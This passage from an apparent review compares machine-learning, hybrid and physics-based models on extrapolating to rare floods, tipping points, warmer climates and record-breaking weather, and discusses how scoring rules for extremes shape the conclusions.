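Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the deletion test on 531 American basins with an LSTM, the same type of hybrid as in the Swiss study, and HBV alone. The LSTM was slightly better on floods with return periods up to 25 years. On rarer floods the models performed about equally, and whether the LSTM or the hybrid ranked higher depended on the random initial weights. For the rarest floods, the typical error was close to 60% for all three.

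Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *δHBV1.1p-hydroDL*, reached a more favourable conclusion about hybrids. Their improved hybrid beat an LSTM on floods with a return period of five years or more, and its advantage was larger for rarer floods. For floods with a return period of at least 50 years, its median score was 0.06 higher, and its peak errors were lower in 80% of cases. Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Physics-informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, suggest that hybrids do better because they conserve mass and because their flow depends on how much water is stored. Given the result for the mass-conserving LSTM, the dependence on stored water is probably essential.

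### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Frame and colleagues compared the LSTM with conventional models, while Song and colleagues compared it with a hybrid, and an LSTM can outperform a conventional model such as Sacramento but still do worse than a good hybrid.

These tests also withhold less from the network than they seem to, because the five-year threshold is different for every river but a single network trains on all of them. A flow of 40 mm a day might be a 100-year flood on a gentle river and an ordinary flow on a wet mountain stream. The network can then do well through translocation, because it has trained on flows of that size elsewhere. The output limit matters only on rivers with very high flows. In the test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the limit was 83.9 mm and the LSTM's highest prediction was 78.9 mm. The hybrid did better than the LSTM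 on the rarest floods in the rainy Pacific Northwest. Of the ten basins there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's limit.

The ranking depends on which rivers are in the test, and the LSTM tended to do better in the dry central United States. Short, intense storms there can send water straight over the ground into the river, but in HBV all water must first pass through a store, which spreads out the peak. The hybrid's LSTM can adjust how fast water moves between stores, but only within a range fixed in advance, and it reached the edge of that range in the most intense storms.

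The ranking of hybrids and LSTMs can also change with the software or the random starting weights, so it is weak evidence about the two kinds of model in general. From August to October 2024, Chaopeng Shen, a co-author of the Song study, debated the comparison with Acuña Espinoza in the public comments on the paper by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues. Using its own software, Shen's group had obtained better results from the hybrid. Shen also objected that the paper compared five combined LSTMs with a single hybrid, and that the test years lay between training years instead of in a separate period. In *Response to CC1* (2024), Acuña Espinoza defended the hybrid's implementation and the experiments.

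### Hourly floods across the United States

In September 2026 the same group tested a hybrid on a much larger scale, simulating hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of river (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026, *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*). The hybrid captured 33% more of the floods with a return period of at least 50 years than the current National Water Model did, and 159% more than an LSTM system built for operational use. A flood counted as captured if the predicted peak was within 20% of the measured size and within three hours of the measured time.

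They also compared the hybrid with a stronger research LSTM on a smaller set of well-studied basins. Overall the two were about equal, with median scores of 0.710 for the hybrid and 0.726 for the LSTM. But for floods rarer than the 100-year level, the typical error in peak size was 59% for the LSTM and roughly 39% for the hybrid.

The models trained on earlier years, with any large floods left in, and were tested on 2009–2018, so this was not a deletion test. The hybrid and the research LSTM also used different rainfall data, so the gap between them may not be due to the models alone. Yang and colleagues add that their hybrid still performs poorly in dry, steep and snowy basins.

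Comparing two versions of the hybrid avoids the problem of different rainfall data. One version lacked the quick routes to the river, including a rule for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. Adding these routes raised the median score only from 0.706 to 0.710, but it reduced peak errors for floods of every return period, most of all for sharp floods in small, dry basins. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had suggested that such a fast route might help. Both versions conserve mass, so the improvement came from a more specific assumption about how water reaches the river.

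## Experiments in which the process itself changes

In the cyclone and flood experiments, the process stayed the same and only the size of the event was new. A warming climate or a newly paved hillside changes the process itself, or the outside conditions it depends on. Researchers can study such changes in a simulation, where they control the change and know the correct forecast.

As with the paved hillside, the results depend on whether the changing quantity is one of the network's inputs. If it is not, the network has to infer the change from other data or from the passage of time.

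### A tipping point in one equation

Some systems respond to a slow change with a sudden jump. Suppose a quantity $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r+x-x^3$$

where $r$ is an outside condition that slowly rises. When $r$ is 0, $x$ comes to rest at −1 or at 1, depending on where it starts. If it starts at −1 and $r$ rises to 0.3, the resting value moves only to −0.79. But once $r$ passes 0.385, no resting value is left below zero, and $x$ climbs to about 1.15. This is a tipping point. Lowering $r$ slightly does not bring $x$ back, because the upper resting value lasts until $r$ falls below −0.385. This dependence on the past is known as hysteresis.

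A record that ends when $r$ is 0.3 contains only values of $x$ between −1 and −0.79. Anyone who knew the form of the equation could calculate the jump, but a smooth curve fitted to those values would continue their gentle rise.

### Forecasting past a tipping point

In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, Patel and Ott (2022) tested whether a network can forecast such a change from data that end before it. They used a reservoir computer, a network with fixed, random internal connections, in which training adjusts only the output weights. They trained it to predict the next state of a simulated system from the current one, then ran it with its own predictions as input.

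The network's only information about the drift was an extra input that rose by the same small amount at every step, while the drifting parameter itself followed an exponential curve.

The main test used the Lorenz-63 system with a rising parameter $\rho$. When $\rho$ is below about 166, the system repeats a regular cycle. Above that, it becomes chaotic and ranges over many states it never visited before. The training data ended when $\rho$ was 162. The network's forecasts still switched from the cycle to chaos, though somewhat late, and the distribution of values after the switch was close to the true one.

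| System | Training data | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63, from cycle to chaos | $\rho$ rises from about 154 to 162 | Right change, somewhat late |
| The same | $\rho$ rises by only 0.1 | No change |
| The same, with random disturbances | $\rho$ rises by only 0.1 | Right change |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (a model of irregular waves) | No disturbances | A change, but wrong behaviour afterwards |
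| The same, with tiny disturbances | Small random pushes at every step | Right change, with an error in timing |
| Lorenz-63, from rest to chaos, with hysteresis and disturbances | States near the resting point | Leaves the resting point, then runs off to impossible values |

Patel and Ott attribute the success to the drift itself. As $\rho$ rose, the cycle shifted a little, so the training data covered a band of states instead of a single loop, and the network could learn how the motion varied across the band. When $\rho$ hardly moved, the band was too thin for this. Random disturbances helped because they pushed the system off its cycle and showed how it behaves nearby, whereas measurement noise reveals no new states.

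Rare extremes in the training data also helped. The Ikeda map is a system that makes occasional large excursions before its tipping point and frequent ones after it. In a test on this map, the network could not consistently forecast behaviour after the tipping point unless the training data included a few of these excursions.

The case with hysteresis was the hardest, presumably because the states after the jump lie far from those before it. Patel and Ott then built a hybrid model by adding the Lorenz equations with two of their three constants doubled. These equations were useless alone, but the hybrid forecast the tipping point and the chaos after it in more than 99% of runs, although again with errors in timing. However, the added equations contained the true course of $\rho$, which the network had never received, so the hybrid may have succeeded partly because the equations supplied the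 future changes in the outside condition as well as the form of the process.

A network's settings also affected whether it could forecast the change. When Patel and Ott chose the settings only by the accuracy of short forecasts, the network in the main test never left its cycle. It succeeded when they also checked whether long runs reproduced the statistics of older data. Both checks used only data from before the forecast, so a forecaster could do the same. But few forecasters have data as good as Patel and Ott's. In the hysteresis test, the network trained on about 30,000 readings of all three variables, with almost no measurement error.

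### Learning from a simulated past

No measurements exist yet for the climate of 2090, so researchers sometimes treat a simulator's output as if it were reality. In this "pseudo-reality" design, they train a network on the simulated past and check its predictions against the simulated future, which is known.

Failure in such a test is more informative than success. Simulators are simpler than the world, so a network that cannot extrapolate a simulator's rules is unlikely to do better with real processes. Success shows only that the network can extrapolate that simulator's rules, which may not describe the future correctly.

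Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, used a very simple simulator of the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis:

$$G=\varepsilon(\mathrm{CO_2})\cdot R\cdot V\cdot f_T\cdot f_D\cdot f_S+\text{noise}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an efficiency that depends on carbon dioxide, $R$ is sunlight, $V$ is the share of that sunlight the vegetation absorbs, and the three factors $f$ describe stress from cold, from dry air and from dry soil. The weather came from a climate model's simulations of the past and the future. The training data covered 1850 to the present and also included wind speed, which has no effect on $G$. Four of the researchers each built a model without knowing which input was which.

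All four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 at sites on other continents, but three of them scored below 0.6 in the changed climate. These scores are normalised so that 0.5 is no better than predicting the average. On the scale used for the river models, where that level is 0, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 correspond to about 0.89, 0.57 and 0.33. Models that predicted well in new places therefore did not always predict well in a new climate, even though the formula never changed and the models received its inputs.

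The LSTM extrapolated best, which Reimers and colleagues link to its built-in maximum output. In the formula, the stress factors and the vegetation factor stop growing in extreme weather, and most of the models had not learned this from the data. The LSTM had to level off in any case. The same property that prevents the Swiss LSTM from predicting a great flood was an advantage here, because it happened to suit the process. (With only one model of each type, the test is weak evidence about LSTMs in general.)

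### The Oroville storm in a warmer and a cooler world

In February 2017 an atmospheric river, a long and narrow band of very moist air, contributed to damage at the Oroville dam in California, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) forecast this storm from three starting states: the real atmosphere, and the same atmosphere with temperatures changed to match either the pre-industrial climate or the late 21st century under high emissions. They compared four weather networks with MPAS-A, a physics-based model whose forecasts stood in for reality.

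The table shows what happened to the future warming about 1.5 km above the sea. The study presents the results as maps, without percentages.

| Model | Added warming after 24 hours | Effect of also adjusting the pressure fields |
|---|---|---|
| MPAS-A | Kept almost everywhere | Always adjusted |
| Pangu-Weather and GraphCast | Partly lost, but the broad pattern remained | Further from MPAS-A |
| AFNO (the design behind FourCastNet) | Almost entirely lost | Closer to MPAS-A |
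| SFNO (a newer version of AFNO) | Almost entirely lost, more so than in AFNO | Much closer, though still too weak over the ocean |

The last column matters because warm air expands, which raises the height at which the pressure falls to a given value, so a starting state with warmer air and the old heights is physically inconsistent. MPAS-A corrects the heights before it starts, but the networks received the inconsistent state. AFNO and SFNO depend strongly on these heights, so part of their apparent failure to extrapolate came from this inconsistency. The inconsistency does not explain why Pangu-Weather and GraphCast did worse with the adjusted fields.

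None of the four networks takes sea temperature or carbon dioxide as an input. The researchers could warm both the sea and the air in MPAS-A, but the networks' only information about the warming came from their atmospheric inputs.

Over the dam, MPAS-A's future storm contained about 4 kg more water vapour per square metre at its first peak and 6 kg more at its second. Three of the networks predicted smaller increases, and SFNO predicted hardly any. For the much smaller change from the pre-industrial climate to the present one, MPAS-A gave an increase of about 1 kg, or 5–6%, and AFNO, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast gave similar values. AFNO could also overestimate this increase relative to MPAS-A. At the first peak, it averaged 1.08 kg across 540 AFNO forecasts and 0.56 kg across 21 MPAS-A forecasts.

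The networks handled the small change fairly well but not the large one. The comparison covers only one storm and one simulator, and Baño-Medina and colleagues warn that MPAS-A's response to warming is uncertain.

### Climate models that receive the sea temperature

A learned climate model runs for decades instead of days, and it usually receives sea surface temperature as an input throughout. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight such models from six groups. With one small exception, the models trained on ERA5 data from 1979–2014. They then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so the last ten years were outside the training period.

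The rules did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a network can use it as a clock and memorise when each El Niño happened. Patel and Ott had deliberately supplied a clock, but with only 36 years of data, a clock can do more harm than good.

Most of the learned models reproduced the average climate of ERA5 more closely than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4 did, but unlike GFDL-CM4, they had been trained on ERA5. The learned models differed much more in how well they followed the warming of 2015–2024 and in how they responded when Henn and colleagues raised every sea temperature by 2 or 4 °C. The true response to those increases is unknown, but physics-based models consistently show land warming more than the sea, for well-understood reasons.

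| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to seas 2 or 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | Followed fairly well | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Followed fairly well | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Followed fairly well | General warming, nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | Followed less well | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

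The three models that reproduced recent warming less well were also the ones that cooled the land. With so few models this could be chance, but it suggests that testing on a held-out decade with a trend reveals this error better than scoring the average climate.

DLESyM is purely data-driven, so a model can respond plausibly without physical equations. But DLESyM had two advantages. It had trained on the first 18 months of the test decade, and it received a warmer surface everywhere, because its developers fill in "sea temperatures" over land by interpolation and the experiment raised those values too. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 received a warmer sea next to unchanged values over land. Henn and colleagues doubt that the treatment of land explains all the differences between the models' responses, since ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM treat land in a similar way and gave opposite results.

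Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, suggests a more general cause, which is that a network learns to rely on persistence because weather usually changes little from one step to the next. If the sea suddenly becomes warmer, the network keeps the air much as it was, whereas a physics-based model would warm it.

Agreement among the learned models is weak evidence that they are right about a warmer world, because it comes largely from their all imitating ERA5. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how far five of the AIMIP models disagreed about monthly temperatures over land, after removing each model's long-term average. The variance between models was 0.73 °C² in the training years and 0.69 °C² in the test decade. It rose to 1.42 °C² with seas 2 °C warmer, though this figure ranged from 0.78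 to 1.70 °C² depending on the models and months included. The variance between five physics-based models was already 2.18 °C² in the training years, but these models spread too widely around ERA5 and had larger average errors.

A newer version of ACE2 also performs better on weather than on climate. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that this version follows the observed temperature history more closely than ACE2-ERA5 does. Its ensemble is well calibrated for weather forecasts, but the observed global average for a year often falls well outside the ensemble's range, and the model misses the warmest years in particular.

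### Right about rain, wrong about radiation

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, looked more closely at how three learned models respond when the sea is 2 °C warmer everywhere. They compared the three with AM4, the atmospheric part of GFDL-CM4.

| | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2-ERA5 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the heaviest 0.1% of daily rain in the tropics, per °C | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |
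| Extra warming over land | Yes | Yes | No, and some land cools | Too weak |
| Extra warming high above the tropics | Yes | Yes | Much too weak | Much too weak |
| Net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere | More energy lost | Not available | More energy lost, but less than in AM4 | More energy gained |

The rainfall results are surprisingly good. Global average rainfall also rose in all three learned models by about as much as in AM4, and physics-based models generally give an increase of about 3% per degree of warming. Zhang and Merlis suggest that today's weather already contains the relationships needed to predict this increase. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and tropical rain increases sharply once the air column contains about 50 mm of it. A network that has learned both relationships can apply them in a warmer world.

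Part of the agreement in total rain comes from errors that cancel out, so a test that checked only the total would have missed them. In a warmer climate, it should take more water vapour to start heavy rain. This threshold rose too little in some of the learned models, which adds rain. At the highest levels of water vapour, all three learned models increased the rain less than AM4 did, which reduces the total.

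The last row of the table shows a more serious error. A warmer planet has to lose more energy to space, or it would go on warming without limit, but cBottle gained energy when the sea was 2 °C warmer everywhere. Its response was correct when Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the sea, perhaps because El Niño had produced similar patches in its training data. Those data contained no similar example of warming everywhere.

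NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 overall. It computes large-scale air movements from physical equations and learns the rest, which probably explains its realistic warming over land and high above the tropics. But the warmed simulation became unstable with one set of sea temperatures, so Zhang and Merlis had to use another, and on some types of processor it drifted until it failed.

### Carbon dioxide as an input

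Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs prevents memorisation, but the model then cannot show the gas's separate effect. Earlier versions of ACE2 received carbon dioxide as an input, and Henn and colleagues think its absence is the likely reason ACE2.1 reproduces past warming less well. But even a model that receives carbon dioxide and reproduces past warming may not have learned the gas's effect, because sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together.

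*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* describes experiments that separate the effect of sea temperature from that of carbon dioxide. The researchers trained a version of ACE2 on simulated history from SHiELD, a physics-based model. They then ran both models with the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. SHiELD still produced almost as much warming as the sea temperatures implied, while the network produced far too little. In training, the network had linked some of the warming that comes from the sea to carbon dioxide instead.

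Another version learned from a wider range of climates. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) notes that earlier emulators had trained only on ERA5 or on simulations with present-day or observed sea temperatures. ACE2-SOM trained on SHiELD simulations of stable climates with one, two and four times the present amount of carbon dioxide. It reproduced a climate with three times the present amount, including the frequency of extreme rain. It had not trained on that climate, but it was interpolating between climates it had trained on.

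The network failed when the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in the present climate. The sea takes years to warm after such a change, but the network's atmosphere reached its fully warmed state within about 90 days, which violated the conservation of energy. The carbon dioxide level and the sea temperature were each within the range of the training data, but the combination was new because high carbon dioxide always came with a warm sea in those data.

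Giving a model the changing driver as an input is therefore not enough if that driver always varied together with something else in the training data. The developers largely solved this by adding SHiELD simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random while the sea warmed. The new model separated the effects of carbon dioxide and sea warming better, including in combinations it had not been trained on, and needed about 25% fewer training examples than either earlier version.

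Observations cannot provide such combinations because the Earth has had only one history, so the network has to learn them from a simulator, SHiELD. Its success shows that it matches SHiELD. Physics-based models still give different estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, so SHiELD's estimate could be wrong, and a network that imitates SHiELD perfectly would reproduce any error in it.

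## Forecasts of record-breaking weather compared with what happened

Forecasters find out within days whether a weather forecast was right, so researchers can use record-breaking weather to test extrapolation without deleting data or simulating a future. In April 2026, a study of deterministic forecasts found that a physics-based model forecast records better than AI models did. In October, two studies of ensemble forecasts found that AI models were better at forecasting record heat. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score forecasts of rare events, and some from which dataset they take as the truth.

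### Errors that grew with the margin

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three deterministic neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. For every grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017, which they treat as the networks' training period. They counted any more extreme value in 2018 or 2020 as a record. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

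The networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). This gap was widest in short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

The networks' forecasts were too cool for record heat, too warm for record cold and too weak for record wind, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. The networks also forecast too few records. HRES forecast roughly the right number, and its errors grew much less with the margin.

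Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks behave as if each place had a soft cap close to the most extreme value in its training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to "an implicit ceiling". In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke says that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". In the study's preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested only deterministic models but expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulties.

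The result held in both years and across seasons and climate zones. It also held when HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were judged against the same data, and when the cases selected were those in which the forecast, and not the outcome, broke the record.

### Why a perfect forecast looks too low on records

An error that grows with the margin does not prove that a ceiling exists, because a perfect forecast of the average would show one too. Networks trained on squared error estimate such an average, as in the river example with its 28 mm forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured from its usual value, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct average forecast is 0, and over many such days its errors cancel out. Now keep only the days on which the temperature turned out to be above some level $u$. The average temperature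 on those days is

$$E[Y\mid Y>u]=\frac{\varphi(u)}{1-\Phi(u)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The forecast of 0 is therefore 2.37 too low, on average, on days above 2, and 3.28 too low on days above 3.

| Days kept | Average shortfall if the forecaster knows only the distribution | Average shortfall if the forecast accounts for 90% of the variance |
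|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| Above 2 | 2.37 | 0.24 |
| Above 3 | 3.28 | 0.33 |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, as it did for the networks, even though this forecast has no upper limit and no flaws. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution, a perfect forecast of the mean is too low, on average, for outcomes above a threshold, provided that some outcomes could also have fallen below it. With the same forecast information, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

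In the last column, the effect shrinks as forecasts improve. Zhang and colleagues measured the growth using forecasts made two days ahead, when much of the uncertainty about temperature has gone, so selection might explain only part of it. We cannot tell from the proof how large that part is.

Selection also cannot explain by itself why HRES did better on the same events. Suppose a perfect simulator produced one possible version of tomorrow, drawn at random from the same normal distribution. Its forecasts would average 0 whatever the weather then did, so on days above 2 they would also be 2.37 too low on average. Its squared error would be larger than that of the average forecast, because its forecasts scatter. So HRES must differ from such a simulator, or the networks must fall short of a perfect average. HRES may have more information about the next few days, it may forecast extremes too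 often, or the data used as the truth may be biased towards it.

Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's small errors on records to the fact that a single run does not shrink towards the average. In their data, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of heat records. We would expect about half if HRES were equivalent to another member of a well-calibrated ensemble. So HRES probably also ran warmer than the ensemble or contained more information, as a higher-resolution run might well do.

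### Scores that penalise different mistakes

Selecting events by their outcome creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If nobody checks the days without a record, a forecaster can improve the score by predicting records all the time. The outcome-weighted squared error has this flaw. It averages the squared error over the observed records only:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{\text{records}}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

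Here $x_i$ is the forecast, $y_i$ the outcome and $R$ the number of records. In the normal example with a record of 2, forecasting 2.37 every day minimises this score, although the temperature exceeds 2 on only 2.3% of days.

The threshold-weighted squared error counts every day but only the part of the error that concerns values beyond the record $t$. For heat it is

$$s(x,y)=(y-t)_+^2-(x-t)_+^2-2(y-x)(x-t)_+$$

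where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. With a record of 40 °C, the two scores treat errors of the same size very differently:

| Forecast | Outcome | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 41 °C (missed record) | 4 | 1 |
| 41 °C | 39 °C (false alarm) | Not counted | 3 |
| 41 °C | 43 °C (record forecast, but too low) | 4 | 4 |
| 37 °C | 39 °C (no record, none forecast) | Not counted | 0 |

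This score penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss. The best forecast under it is the true average, so the score suits networks trained on squared error. It also doesn't distinguish between forecasts below the record, so a model that never predicts a record can still score well.

In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues proposed a way around the problem in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They first convert each single-valued forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what happened when the model issued similar forecasts. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must not lead to lower predicted values. They then score the probabilities for values beyond the record. If a model always forecasts 37 °C before a 41 °C day and 34 °C before a 36 °C day, the conversion corrects the temperatures, and the model gets credit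 for telling the days apart.

Under this score, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain, at every lead time from one to ten days. But the score measures only potential performance, because the correction is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on. When Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, their ranking mostly stayed the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between potential and achieved scores generally grew at more extreme thresholds, where there are fewer examples for fitting the correction.

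*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applied all three scores to the same forecasts. Zhang is also the first author of the April study. The paper compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer network, Aurora, on the records of 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF estimates of the weather, and the paper also used these estimates as the truth when scoring the forecasts.

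HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind on the outcome-weighted score, as in the April study. It was the worst of the four at longer lead times on the threshold-weighted score. On the score for potential, HRES was best at short lead times, but Aurora and GraphCast beat it for cold records at longer lead times, and Aurora was best for heat at ten days.

The counts of misses and false alarms, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, explain most of this:

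| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
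| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES caught more than half of the heat records, but it forecast three records for every two that occurred, and about two-thirds of those forecasts were wrong. An outcome-weighted score does not reflect these false alarms. The threshold-weighted score can instead favour a model that misses records. At longer lead times, Pangu-Weather often did better on this score than HRES and GraphCast, although it missed most of the records.

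Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted score into two parts, one for how well a model tells record days from other days and one for how far its forecast values are from those observed. The models were similar in the first part, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest, and differed mainly in the second. This suggests that the networks can recognise an approaching record. But GraphCast's forecast temperatures, taken at face value, still gave no warning of 70% of the heat records.

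### AI ensembles and the heat of 2022

An ensemble already gives probabilities, so the correction is unnecessary. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of a network called GenCast), on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared the AI ensembles with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble and with a statistically corrected version of it. The statistical correction adjusts the ECMWF ensemble's average and spread at each grid cell, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. National weather services routinely make similar corrections.

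The forecast probabilities of a record were judged with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). It covers all days and is a proper score, so exaggerating the risk does not help.

| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
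| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed per record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |

The ranges in the first row cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. In about four in ten heat records, the actual weather was hotter than all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble.

As 19 July 2022 approached, the physics-based ensemble members for London converged on temperatures that were too low. All of them were too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first, but later forecasts corrected this.

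The first row of the table is the most striking but not the best evidence, because it covers only days when a record occurred. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, partly because it forecast records too often. The AI ensembles also had slightly more members (56 and 64), which gave them more chances to include a very hot forecast. The second and third rows do not select days by whether a record occurred, and the AI ensembles still did best in them.

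A simple correction to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement in the Brier score, without any change to the model itself. Much of the model's trouble with record heat therefore comes from local bias and too narrow a spread. The AI ensembles still scored significantly better than the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 comparisons for heat extremes, at various thresholds and lead times.

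Wessel and colleagues conclude that any limits on AI models' ability to extrapolate did not make the AI ensembles' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the leading physics-based ensemble. They do not claim that AI models can extrapolate without limit.

### How far beyond the record?

A temperature 0.1 °C above the old record hardly tests extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore examined how skill changes with record depth, the margin over the old record in year-to-year standard deviations $s$. They moved the threshold from the record $r$ up to $r+ks$, with $k$ between 0 and 2, and scored the forecast probabilities beyond it:

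$$\int_{r+ks}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and the second term is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The score evaluates forecasts of both the chance of passing the threshold and the size of the excess. For cold records, the score uses the lower end of the distribution instead.

The table compares two-day forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble with those from four AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast). The values show how much better each AI ensemble scored than ECMWF's, with ERA5 as the truth, and are negative where it scored worse.

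| | At the record ($k=0$) | Two standard deviations beyond ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Cold, all four | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |
| Wind, the three without GenCast-mini | 16% to 19% | Better for all three |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | −37% |

For heat, the networks' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew beyond the old record. We would expect it to vanish there if the networks could not predict values beyond that record. Ten days ahead, the advantage was smaller, but it still rose from 2–10% at the record to 26–46% at the threshold furthest beyond it. For wind at the same lead time, only ArchesWeatherGen was still ahead at the furthest threshold, while U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble.

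The deepest heat result rests on very little weather, however. Only 28 values in the whole year exceeded the old record by two standard deviations, out of about 4.8 million combinations of place and time. Neighbouring grid cells often share a heatwave, so there were probably even fewer separate events. (For cold and wind there were 203 and 200.)

Most of the improvement for heat also came from days on which nothing happened. At the old record, these days accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain and for 54% to 58% of the gain of the other three. This sounds like a trick, but an honest forecast can produce the same pattern. Suppose that an event happens on 1% of days, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 10% while another always gives it 1%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are made up as follows:

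| | From days without the event | From days with the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.0099 | 0.0081 | 0.0180 |
| Always 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |

The second forecaster gives the true probability and scores much better, although the forecasts look worse on the days that matter most. The comparison at the most extreme heat threshold is similar. The physics-based ensemble gave a total probability more than eight times the observed frequency, so its rivals could score much better than it did by raising fewer false alarms. ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 gave totals of about two-thirds of the observed frequency, and the other two ensembles gave more than twice the observed frequency.

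On the 28 hot values, WeatherNext 2's probabilities were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, by a score that covers the whole forecast distribution. Because these values were selected by what happened, the comparison favours an ensemble that forecasts too many extremes. The AI ensembles' growing advantage in overall forecast quality for heat is real, but it is weak evidence that they predicted record-shattering heat when it occurred.

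Forecasts of extreme cold give better evidence of that. At the coldest threshold, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the events that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average score on those 203 values was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

The two ensemble studies appear to disagree about the physics-based model, since Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records. They defined a separate record for each hour of the day, so many of their records fell at night, when that model underforecasts most. Van Velthoven and colleagues took one maximum per month from the values at midnight and noon UTC, on a much coarser grid. The factor of eight applies only far beyond the record.

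### Which dataset counts as the truth

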